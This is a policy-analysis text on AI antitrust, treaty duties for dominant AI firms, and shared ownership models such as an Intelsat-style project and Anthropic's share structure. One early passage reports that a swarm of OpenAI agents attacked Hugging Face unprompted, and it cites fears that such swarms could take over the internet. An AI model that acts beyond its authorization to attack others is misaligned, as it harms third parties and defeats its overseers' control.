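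### The 2026 dispute over a safety exemption

Antitrust law also limits cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 this conflicted with efforts to make AI safer. American courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which the Supreme Court set out in the Standard Oil case. Under this rule, a court asks whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps it. Joint research into testing for dangerous abilities would probably be allowed. An agreement to delay better models is much riskier legally, because it looks like a cartel restricting output.

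Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that competition could push developers to neglect safety, and that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter them from useful cooperation. He returned to the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause.

In September 2026 the dispute became a major political issue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

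Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The agreement among developers was legally harder. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without government taking part.

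*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to slow down, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

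The case for an antitrust exemption is that no company can safely slow down alone. If Anthropic delays a model by six months and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic loses customers and the dangerous model still arrives. If both delay, neither falls behind the other and both have more time for testing. But a company's lawyers may advise it not to attend a meeting where rivals discuss release dates, however good the reason.

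Opponents suspect the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that was winning. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reported that the companies wanted a broad exemption, which would go further than the narrow waiver Amodei described.

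A slowdown could be profitable. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Howitt's model, a lead that lasted six months on average was worth about $950 million. If an agreement doubled that time, the lead would be worth $1.8 billion. The companies would also save money on training. But this works only if everyone who could overtake them slows down too. An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers of open-weight models, who could use the time to catch up. That makes the agreement less attractive as a cartel and less effective as a safety measure.

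Some customers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Their lawsuit, filed in September, accuses the companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This is only an allegation, and if each company slowed down independently, there would be no agreement to punish. But public statements of support made on the same day are the sort of evidence that plaintiffs look for.

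Most antitrust specialists who have commented want something between a formal exemption and no change. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) collected anonymous answers from experts of varied political views. Nearly all opposed an exemption written by Congress, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. For instance, companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. Several experts feared that Congress would write a clumsy rule that was hard to change, and one noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for limiting competition.

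Another expert doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Agencies could issue guidance to reassure developers about joint testing, but they could not overrule the Court.

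The disagreement may matter less if the government sets the limits itself. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress imposed such limits, the companies would not need to agree on them, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

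Foreign customers would have no vote on either an exemption or a law. An agreement among the leading American developers would delay new models abroad as well as in the United States, even if the companies still competed on price. An American exemption also would not protect the companies from foreign competition authorities. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, Constantin notes, so the developers could not ask it for a matching one.

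## The case for binding international duties on dominant AI firms

If an American court broke up an AI monopoly, customers in Kenya or Peru might benefit, but no American official would have a duty to make sure they did. Supporters of binding international duties want to create one. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dominant AI company can overcharge or refuse customers in many countries at once.
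2. Its home state could stop it, but that government answers to its own voters and may profit from the monopoly.
3. Most other countries buy too little to change the company's behaviour by themselves.
4. Therefore, only an international obligation on the home state can protect people outside it.

The three premises are empirical claims, and any of them could be false. Even if all three are true, they do not sufficiently support the conclusion.

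### Testing the argument

No AI company is dominant today. The OECD finds that the market for foundation models has been dynamic over the past three years, though it sees lasting risks elsewhere in the supply chain. If one did become dominant, its power would easily cross borders, because the company could sell hosted access almost anywhere and switch it off from headquarters.

A home state might profit from its firm's monopoly. Suppose the invented monopolist from earlier, which charges $50 a year for a service that costs $10 to supply, has all its shareholders and a quarter of its customers in its home state. A worldwide price cap of $22 would cost the shareholders about $980 million a year. Customers would gain about $1.9 billion a year, counting lower bills and the benefit to people who could now afford the service. Only a quarter of that gain, about $470 million, would go to customers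 in the home state, so the home state would lose about $510 million a year overall.

The home state would do better to cap the price only within its borders. Its customers would gain the same $470 million, and its shareholders would lose only about $245 million. If h is the fraction of customers who live in the home state, a worldwide cap benefits that country only when

1.89h > 0.98, so h > 0.52.

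Real governments are less calculating than this. One that cared more about consumers than shareholders might accept a worldwide cap, and if foreigners owned much of the company, the home state would have less profit to protect. The example also covers only high prices, not refusals to sell. Refusing foreign customers usually loses the company money and its home state tax revenue, so a home state that allows or orders a refusal probably wants something else, such as a military advantage or a concession in a negotiation.

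The premise about small markets is plausible for most countries. A country with 1 percent of the monopolist's customers brings in about $20 million a year before training costs. If its government demanded changes costing more than that, the company would save money by leaving. It might leave over a smaller sum if it feared that other countries would copy the demand. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, similarly warns in *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025) that small countries may lack the institutions and economic strength to enforce competition law against technology companies.

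Some evidence suggests that companies treat small countries differently. CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 03* (2025), a consumer group's notes from a UN conference, records panellists' complaints that big platforms obey antitrust law in advanced countries but resist it in developing ones, where they press governments to weaken or abolish their rules. These are panel remarks, so they show what competition officials and academics worry about more than how often companies behave this way.

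The premise is false for the European Union and other very large markets, and small countries could also bargain together. Forty countries with 1 percent of the customers each would account for $800 million a year, which the company would be reluctant to lose. But the threat to expel a company works only if the company wants to stay. Countries may be able to use it to bring down prices, but not to keep a company that has already decided to leave.

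The argument's premises show that a home state may fail foreigners and that a small country can't easily protect itself alone, but not that every other protection would fail. Countries might switch to an open-weight model, bargain as a group or put pressure on the home state without a treaty. Supporters of binding duties have to show that none of these would be enough.

Supporters of binding duties also have to explain why a dominant firm's home state, with so little reason to sign, would accept the obligation and keep to it. This is a serious difficulty, but governments often accept an unwelcome duty in return for something they want more, such as secure supplies of chipmaking equipment. They may also sign more readily before they know whose company will dominate. For now, though, the United States can make a good guess, because the three strongest developers are all American.

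States should adopt a treaty only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including any security risks from making a company share powerful AI. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that, if a company becomes dominant and the alternatives are inadequate, a duty on its home state could protect foreigners in ways that their own laws cannot.

### Five possible duties

A treaty would first have to define dominance. Regulators could apply a market-share threshold quickly, but a company with a large share may still have strong rivals. A test of whether customers have an adequate substitute is closer to the actual harm, but lawyers could argue about it for years.

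The most basic duty would be to supply foreign customers on non-discriminatory terms. The home state would require the company to offer a hospital in Ghana the same models, speed and conditions as a similar hospital in Ohio, unless a difference in cost or a specific risk justified different treatment. The rule would have to cover new models, or the company could comply by selling foreigners only last year's models. The rule would not lower a monopoly price, because the company could still charge every customer the same high price.

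A treaty that required one price everywhere could hurt poor countries. Suppose the monopolist charges $50 in rich countries and $15 to another 10 million people in poor countries, who can't pay more. Charging everyone $15 would cut the company's yearly profit before training costs from just over $2 billion to about $520 million, so it would keep the $50 price and lose its customers in poor countries. A sensible treaty would therefore forbid worse terms for foreigners but allow lower prices.

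A duty of notice would require the company to warn customers and their governments, perhaps a year before withdrawing a model, and to maintain the service during the notice period. The right period depends on how long customers need to switch. If a tax office needs 18 months to move to another model, a year's notice still leaves it without a service for six months. The company would need an exception for emergencies, such as a customer using the model to attack computer networks. An independent body would have to review the company's reasons afterwards, because otherwise it could call every cut-off an emergency.

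Compatibility rules would help customers switch faster. The company would have to publish the technical details that other software needs to connect to its models, and let customers take their data and records to a rival. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, recommends that public bodies in the European Union demand similar terms when they buy AI, including exportable logs, plans for keeping services running and a credible way to leave. He also warns that safety controls, licence terms and tuning for particular hardware can make it hard to move a model. Even with perfect compatibility, a hospital would have to test the replacement, since two models can answer the same question differently, and it could not switch if there were no good replacement.

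Joint review of mergers could prevent some companies from becoming dominant. Suppose four developers each have a quarter of their home market, but only two of them sell in a smaller country, each with half the market. If those two merge, the concentration index rises from 2,500 to 3,750 at home and from 5,000 to 10,000 in the smaller country. The home authority might approve the merger because three competitors would remain there, even though the merger would create a monopoly in the smaller country. Under joint review, both countries' authorities would examine the same evidence and agree on conditions.

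Competition officials have already asked for closer cooperation between authorities. According to UNCTAD's *Report of the Ninth United Nations Conference to Review All Aspects* (2025), the deputy head of Russia's competition authority called for deeper cooperation on global mergers. In a session on food markets, other speakers wanted waivers that would let authorities exchange information. A treaty could require merging companies to grant such waivers. But merger review can't stop a company from becoming dominant by building a better model.

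Compulsory licensing would go furthest. Governments already use it for patents, for example by letting another manufacturer pay a fee to make a medicine without the patent owner's consent. For a closed AI model, the home state would have to order the company to give the weights to a licensed operator, who would run the model in a data centre that the developer could not switch off. Customers would still have only hosted access, so fewer people would hold the weights than if the developer had published them. However, someone could steal the weights from the operator. The licence would also have to cover later versions, or it would soon be worth little.

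### A withdrawal from forty countries

Suppose the invented monopolist has 50 million customers who each pay $50 a year, 10 million of them in forty mostly small countries. It gives those countries 30 days' notice that it will replace its best model there with an older one. The company blames a shortage of computing power. One of the countries uses the best model in its tax office and to protect its hospitals' computer networks.

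Without a treaty, a country harmed by a dominant foreign AI company could fine it, but the company might have no local assets to seize. The competition authority in the company's home state might see no harm to its own consumers, who could even get faster service.

Under a treaty, the duty of notice would matter first, because a breach is easy to prove. The treaty requires 12 months' notice and the company gave 30 days. The government complains to the home state's regulator, which must order the company to keep the model running while it investigates. If the regulator does nothing for 60 days, the forty governments can bring a joint case against the home state before an arbitration panel.

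The panel has to decide whether the company is dominant. An open-weight model might adequately replace the company's AI at the tax office but not in the hospitals' network defences. The panel could therefore find the company dominant only for some uses, and limit its supply duty to those uses.

The panel then considers the company's excuse, a 5 percent shortage of computing power. The forty countries account for 20 percent of the use of its systems, and reducing everyone's use by 5 percent would cover the shortage. The company has instead put the whole burden on those countries, so the panel finds that it has discriminated and that the home state broke the treaty by allowing this.

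As a remedy, the home state has to make the company supply the forty countries on the same terms as everyone else. The order should cover the best model the company sells anywhere, because the withdrawn model may be out of date after a year of legal argument. Compatibility rules limit the damage in the meantime by letting the tax office move its records to another developer's model.

If the company still refuses, the home state has to license the model to an operator that will serve the forty countries. How much this helps customers depends on the fee. A fee that replaced the company's lost profit would be $400 million a year, or $40 per customer. With running costs of $10 per customer, the price would stay at the monopoly level of $50. If the operator paid only a fifth of the $1 billion training bill, the fee would be $20 per customer and the price could fall to about $30.

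Joint merger review could have helped only before the company became dominant in these countries. If it had gained that position by buying its last rival there, the authorities could have blocked the purchase or made the company promise to keep supplying these countries.

The treaty is weakest if the home state refuses to comply. Treaty members could retaliate with tariffs, but forty small economies can't do a large one much damage unless bigger countries or suppliers of chipmaking equipment join them. If the home state had ordered the withdrawal, it would probably also claim a national security exception, which trade agreements commonly include. And an order that stopped several competing developers would fall outside a treaty that covered only dominant companies. A treaty meant to protect access would therefore have to limit the home government's orders as well as the company's decisions.

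### Who is asking for what

International officials often describe the problem in similar terms, but they mostly ask for cooperation. The few times they ask for binding rules, the rules concern other matters.

In its 2025 policy brief, UNCTAD writes that the leading technology companies may be considered an oligopoly, and that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belong to none of the main AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. It recommends stronger international governance and coordinated oversight, and its most concrete proposal is public disclosure, in which companies would report how their AI works and how they use data. Reporting could start as voluntary and later become compulsory, with penalties and deployment restrictions for companies that don't comply. This would give foreign governments more information, but no right to be supplied with the companies' AI.

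The United Nations General Assembly adopted a code on monopolies and cartels in 1980, but it doesn't legally bind states. When governments reviewed the code in July 2025, they passed a resolution that asked states to help their competition authorities cooperate but put no duty on the home states of dominant companies. Some speakers at the review conference wanted more, including stronger international cooperation to regulate dominant platforms and AI, and a global initiative for a fair digital economy.

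A year later, UNCTAD told competition officials that "no single authority can oversee a global platform alone". In its opening remarks to the *23rd Session of the Intergovernmental Group of Experts*, it reported that the five largest digital multinationals had raised their share of sales from 21 percent in 2017 to 48 percent in 2025. The figure covers digital companies in general, so it is weak evidence about frontier AI. UNCTAD also reported that governments took 153 actions to restore competition in digital markets in 2024, up from 14 in 2020, which suggests that national authorities can do a good deal. But UNCTAD's *Highly concentrated digital markets put consumers at risk* notes that Africa and Latin America lag behind because their authorities lack capacity and data. The 2026 meeting ended by reaffirming cooperation under the existing code, according to CUTS International's *CUTS Daily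 Bulletin # 03* (2026).

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (the deadline is from Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that need it. He did not include a duty to supply AI or a limit on market power.

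The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be accountable in the way makers of aircraft and medicines are. But according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the only legally binding agreement he asked for was on autonomous weapons. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

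At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said that it had to be "a condition of the sale". A small state could reasonably want both this right to stop using a service and a duty to supply, which protects a country that wants to continue. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would make countries less dependent on foreign data centres but not necessarily on foreign models.

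The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, is also about safety. The full text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes AI that is "widely available to all" as a shared interest, but the signers' commitments concern testing, accountability and warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to maintain ways to shut down their models, which is useful in an emergency, but they don't promise to warn customers before withdrawing one, and the text doesn't require them to supply anyone.

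Lists of the signers differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government listed nine of each. Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The United States did not sign at the launch, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Even a binding version would not bind the United States, the home state of OpenAI and Anthropic, unless it joined.

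To get around this, Macron has argued that companies should have to agree to the principles before they can sell in a market. Large markets could use the same method to demand fair treatment for smaller ones. The European Union, for example, could refuse entry to a company that arbitrarily cut off African customers. But the EU would have to risk losing access to the company's models itself to protect people elsewhere.

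Scholars who write about dependence offer another reason for legal duties. Marciniak argues that market power becomes a form of "private governance" when a company's contracts and technical choices set conditions that other people can't realistically negotiate. He thinks the risk to human rights is greatest when a service is important to social or economic life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and there is no effective way to have them reviewed. All four conditions could hold when a hospital network loses its AI protection without explanation, even if the price had always been fair. Marciniak proposes to address this through European law, public purchasing and public computing capacity, but does not propose a treaty.

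*The Invisible Charter*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, compares frontier developers to the East India Company, which began as a trader and ended up governing territory. It argues that countries gradually lose the power to set their own norms if they can't inspect, copy or refuse a foreign AI system. The paper proposes fairer access to computing power, compulsory transparency about how models behave, and compatibility rules that guarantee customers can leave. These proposals resemble parts of the treaty described above, but the paper does not include a duty to keep supplying a country that wants to stay.

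The Brookings Institution commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls for enforceable international rules on access without requiring a treaty. It responds to a proposal for a standards body led by the United States, which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, made at the G7 summit in June 2026. The commentary recommends accepting the offer but giving governments and civil society a role. It also recommends extending the standards beyond technical matters to cover how AI companies treat others, including connections for application developers and access to computing power.

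The commentary's models are the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks. Neither body's standards are treaties, but countries that ignore the task force risk being blacklisted in financial markets, and national regulators enforce the Basel rules. These examples weaken the claim that only a treaty can protect outsiders. But a financial blacklist works largely because the major financial centres can punish smaller countries that don't comply, whereas enforcing AI standards against the United States would require smaller countries to punish a much larger one.

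## The case for shared international ownership of the leading developer

A duty to supply would leave a dominant AI company with its existing owners and rely on its home state to police it. Other proposals would change who owns the company. If Germany, Japan and Kenya were part-owners, they would get back some of the profit from high prices, and with the right voting rules they could also influence whom the company served.

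One of these proposals, the Forethought plan that gives the United States 52 percent of the votes in a joint project, would deliberately create a monopoly. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, wants a coalition of democracies to have at least a short monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

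MacAskill's main reason is safety. Once AI does much of the research that improves AI, progress could become very fast, and a developer with no rivals could pause to test a new model without being overtaken. It could also hold back the most dangerous uses and more easily protect its weights from theft. But he fears that a single country in control of such a system could establish a world dictatorship. He therefore wants several governments to share control, and expects each to demand safeguards because it fears the others.

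He accepts that the alternatives have advantages. A project run by the US government alone would be less bureaucratic. Private developers under regulation would probably innovate more and leave power less centralized. A United Nations project would be more legitimate, but it could stall in the Security Council and would require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

### How Intelsat worked

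MacAskill's model for shared ownership is Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly owned the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar trace its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

The United States started Intelsat partly to prevent a private monopoly. In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told American regulators that it planned a global satellite system. Its medium-altitude satellites would have needed expensive ground stations. Most calls ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union did and to achieve a quick success in the space race.

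In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company in which the president appointed 3 of the 15 directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Intelsat owned the satellites, COMSAT managed them, and other companies built them under contract. Members invested in the system and paid to use it. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technology.

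Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system. The United States began with about 60 percent, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 points, so the Americans needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block these decisions indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

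Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat. The United States had expected this loss of influence. In exchange, it had gotten a quick agreement and control over the early technical choices, including the use of satellites that stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations.

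Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade before it faced competition from national satellites, regional ones and finally fibre-optic cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination extended the cuts to poor countries. (A single worldwide price can shut out poor customers, as the earlier example showed, but here competition had already lowered it.) Rich countries lost interest in the arrangement, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American motive for supporting it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

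So a country with a large technological lead once chose to share ownership, with little foreign pressure. But the US government was in a stronger position over satellites than it is over AI. It had a monopoly on the rockets, and AT&T's global network was still a plan. Today's AI developers already have customers, shareholders and most of the relevant chips.

The Forethought history acknowledges several such differences. AI matters more to armies than communications satellites did, so the United States may be less willing to share it. The allies now have bargaining power over chips, which could slow the negotiations. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If Washington expects its lead in AI to grow, it has less reason to promise to give up votes later. MacAskill and Hadshar argue only that Intelsat is a promising model if governments build AGI together, not that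 governments should do so.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan of January 2026 names nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their role in the chip supply. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope of making China more willing to join later.

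The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban other training runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved them and could verify that the resulting model would not do much to automate AI research. Today's frontier developers could therefore continue as contractors but could not compete independently at the frontier.

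The Forethought plan divides ownership as follows:

- 52 percent for the United States;
- 15 percent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 percent for countries "in good standing", half of it split equally and half by population;
- 23 percent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

A country can be in good standing without joining or investing, but it must not attack members or train frontier models without permission. In return, it gets a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Suppose 190 countries qualify, and one of them has 1 percent of their combined population. Its equal share would be about 0.026 percent of the profits, and its population-based share would be another 0.05 percent. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, that country would get about $760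 million. The plan's main punishment is to cut off all AI-related trade between members and any country that loses its good standing.

Shared ownership also changes what the home state wants. In the earlier example, the home state owned the whole monopolist and had a quarter of its customers, so a worldwide price cap of $22 cost it about $510 million a year overall. With only 52 percent of the shares, its lost profit would be about $510 million instead of $980 million, and its customers would still gain about $470 million. The overall cost to the home state would fall to about $40 million. If h is again the fraction of customers who live there, it would favour the cap when

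1.89h > 0.98 × 0.52, so h > 0.27.

That is about half the previous threshold. A smaller member with 2 percent of both the shares and the customers would also favour the cap, but it might have no say over prices.

### Who could pass or block a decision

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone. The major decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether a country is in good standing. Pricing is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently set prices by itself.

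For major decisions, the Forethought plan contains two different rules. MacAskill's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. His draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. If every share carries a vote, the results are:

| | Summary | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pass a major decision | The United States and at least five other founders, if they and their supporters have two-thirds of the votes | The United States and any countries with another 14.7 percentage points |
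| Who can block one | The United States, any four founders, or countries with more than a third of the votes | The United States, or countries with more than a third of the votes |

Under both rules, the nine founders could pass anything they all agreed on, since they hold 67 percent of the votes. The rules differ most in how they treat a minority of founders. Four founders with average stakes would together have 7.5 percent of the votes, enough to block a major decision under the summary but far too few under the draft treaty.

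It is also unclear which shares count. Companies may buy shares but may not vote, and MacAskill doesn't specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all shares or only of those that carry votes. Suppose only voting shares count, and that companies hold n of the 100 points. The American share of the vote is then

52 / (100 − n),

which reaches two-thirds when n is 22. If companies bought all 23 points on sale, the United States would have 67.5 percent of the votes, and under the draft treaty it could make every major decision alone. It would also have 67.5 percent on the first day, before anyone had bought those points, if unsold shares carried no votes.

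It is similarly unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing would carry votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would get profits but no votes. If so, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies held 12 points. The founders' rule would prevent all this, because the Americans would always need five allies. Any government considering the plan should insist that the treaty itself include that rule.

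MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States ignores a vote. Half the project's computing power would be outside the country, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them without the consent of six founders. He concedes that the United States might reject the switches. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only its own.

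He also worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, including the risk that the project would abuse its own monopoly. He presents the plan as a work in progress, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and doesn't intend to develop it further. He has become more hesitant about it since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

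### Buying shares in the developers

A less ambitious proposal would leave the developers as private companies. Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The home state would still regulate those companies but would promise not to nationalize them, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign investors to sell their shares.

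The model could work with several companies or with one, and Bostrom doesn't say which would be better. In his one-company example, the home state obstructs competitors and waives antitrust law so that the chosen company can buy them. A foreign country and its citizens might own up to 20 percent. The model's main practical advantage is speed, because companies and investors could use existing property law without waiting for a treaty or government funding.

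Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by the United States alone. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be

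1 − 0.042 = 0.96.

Bostrom estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and the comparison measures stakes in a company, not whether small shareholders have any power. He admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though governments or charities could buy shares on their behalf.

Shares also cost money. If investors already expect a company to become a monopoly, its share price will include much of the expected profit, so buying shares works more like insurance than a gift. For example, a country might have 1 percent of the invented monopolist's customers and own 1 percent of its shares. Each year those customers pay the company $20 million more than it costs to serve them. The company makes $1 billion after paying for training, so the country's shareholders are entitled to $10 million, half of what the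 customers overpaid. The home state would tax the profit first, which Bostrom recognizes as a reason for other countries to prefer something like Intelsat. Under MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing would receive their shares free.

Foreign shareholders would also need protection from the home state. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, or designing them to run only while enough countries keep sending an electronic signal. If there were nine countries and at least four had to signal, it would take six staying silent to shut the data centres down. He doubts that foreign investment would stop rivals from building their own AI, because the United States might still restrict exports of the best models. He describes today's industry as an imperfect version of his model, and offers the model for comparison with other options, not because he has "a very high level of conviction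 in it".

### What an Anthropic share buys

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which makes it possible to check how much control an investor in a leading developer can buy. The company described its share classes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with American regulators before the sale:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
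|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent on most shareholder matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on most shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

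If a foreign government's investment fund bought a fraction *a* of the Class A shares, it would have 0.499*a* of the votes on most matters. A tenth of the shares would carry about 5 percent of the votes. The founders would outvote even a fund that owned every Class A share, and the fund could not choose most of the directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, so a large investment doesn't necessarily bring votes.

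The exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share. Its votes then follow the split among Class A holders, who decide the matter. But the founders are large Class A holders themselves. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million shares, for a total of 1.68 billion, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company. That implies about 17 billion shares altogether, so the founders own about a tenth of the company. Their share of the Class A vote is larger because Class N shares don't count toward it.

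For now, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The special share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust would still elect most of the board, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on.

Foreign governments have no role in choosing Anthropic's trustees, and nobody abroad can vote them out, though the trustees may well care about people in other countries. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the trustees choose their own successors, and that the agreement governing the trust is not public. The four trustees in October were the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the head of a national security think tank in Washington, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and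 a Harvard physicist.

Anthropic has a reason to limit its shareholders' power, because investors who wanted quick profits might object if it delayed a dangerous model. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had no extra votes before the listing, and that the company wanted to help insulate them from such pressure. But extra votes would also insulate them from a foreign government that buys shares because it fears losing access to the company's AI.

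Such a government might have more success in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described it as set to become the most valuable company of this type. Bostrom suggests that other governments could sue such a company in American courts if it neglected its purpose. Under Delaware law, an investor needs only $2 million of a listed company's stock to bring such a case. But directors have a lot of discretion in how they balance these interests, so a government that had lost access would probably struggle to win.

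A share in Anthropic therefore offers a financial stake but little control. Bostrom's model allows this, although he would ideally like votes to be spread widely. One of his illustrative share classes carries 1,000 votes per share and could go to founders. If founders held one such share for every 1,000 ordinary shares, they would have half the votes. Governments that wanted control as well as profits would need either seats on the board or a limit on special voting shares.

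### A rival owned by middle powers

Countries that can't get control of the leading developer could build another one together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes this for "bridge powers", countries with substantial research talent and computing power that can't stay at the frontier alone. They would pool money, chips, data and researchers to train a model, then license it to members or share it another way.

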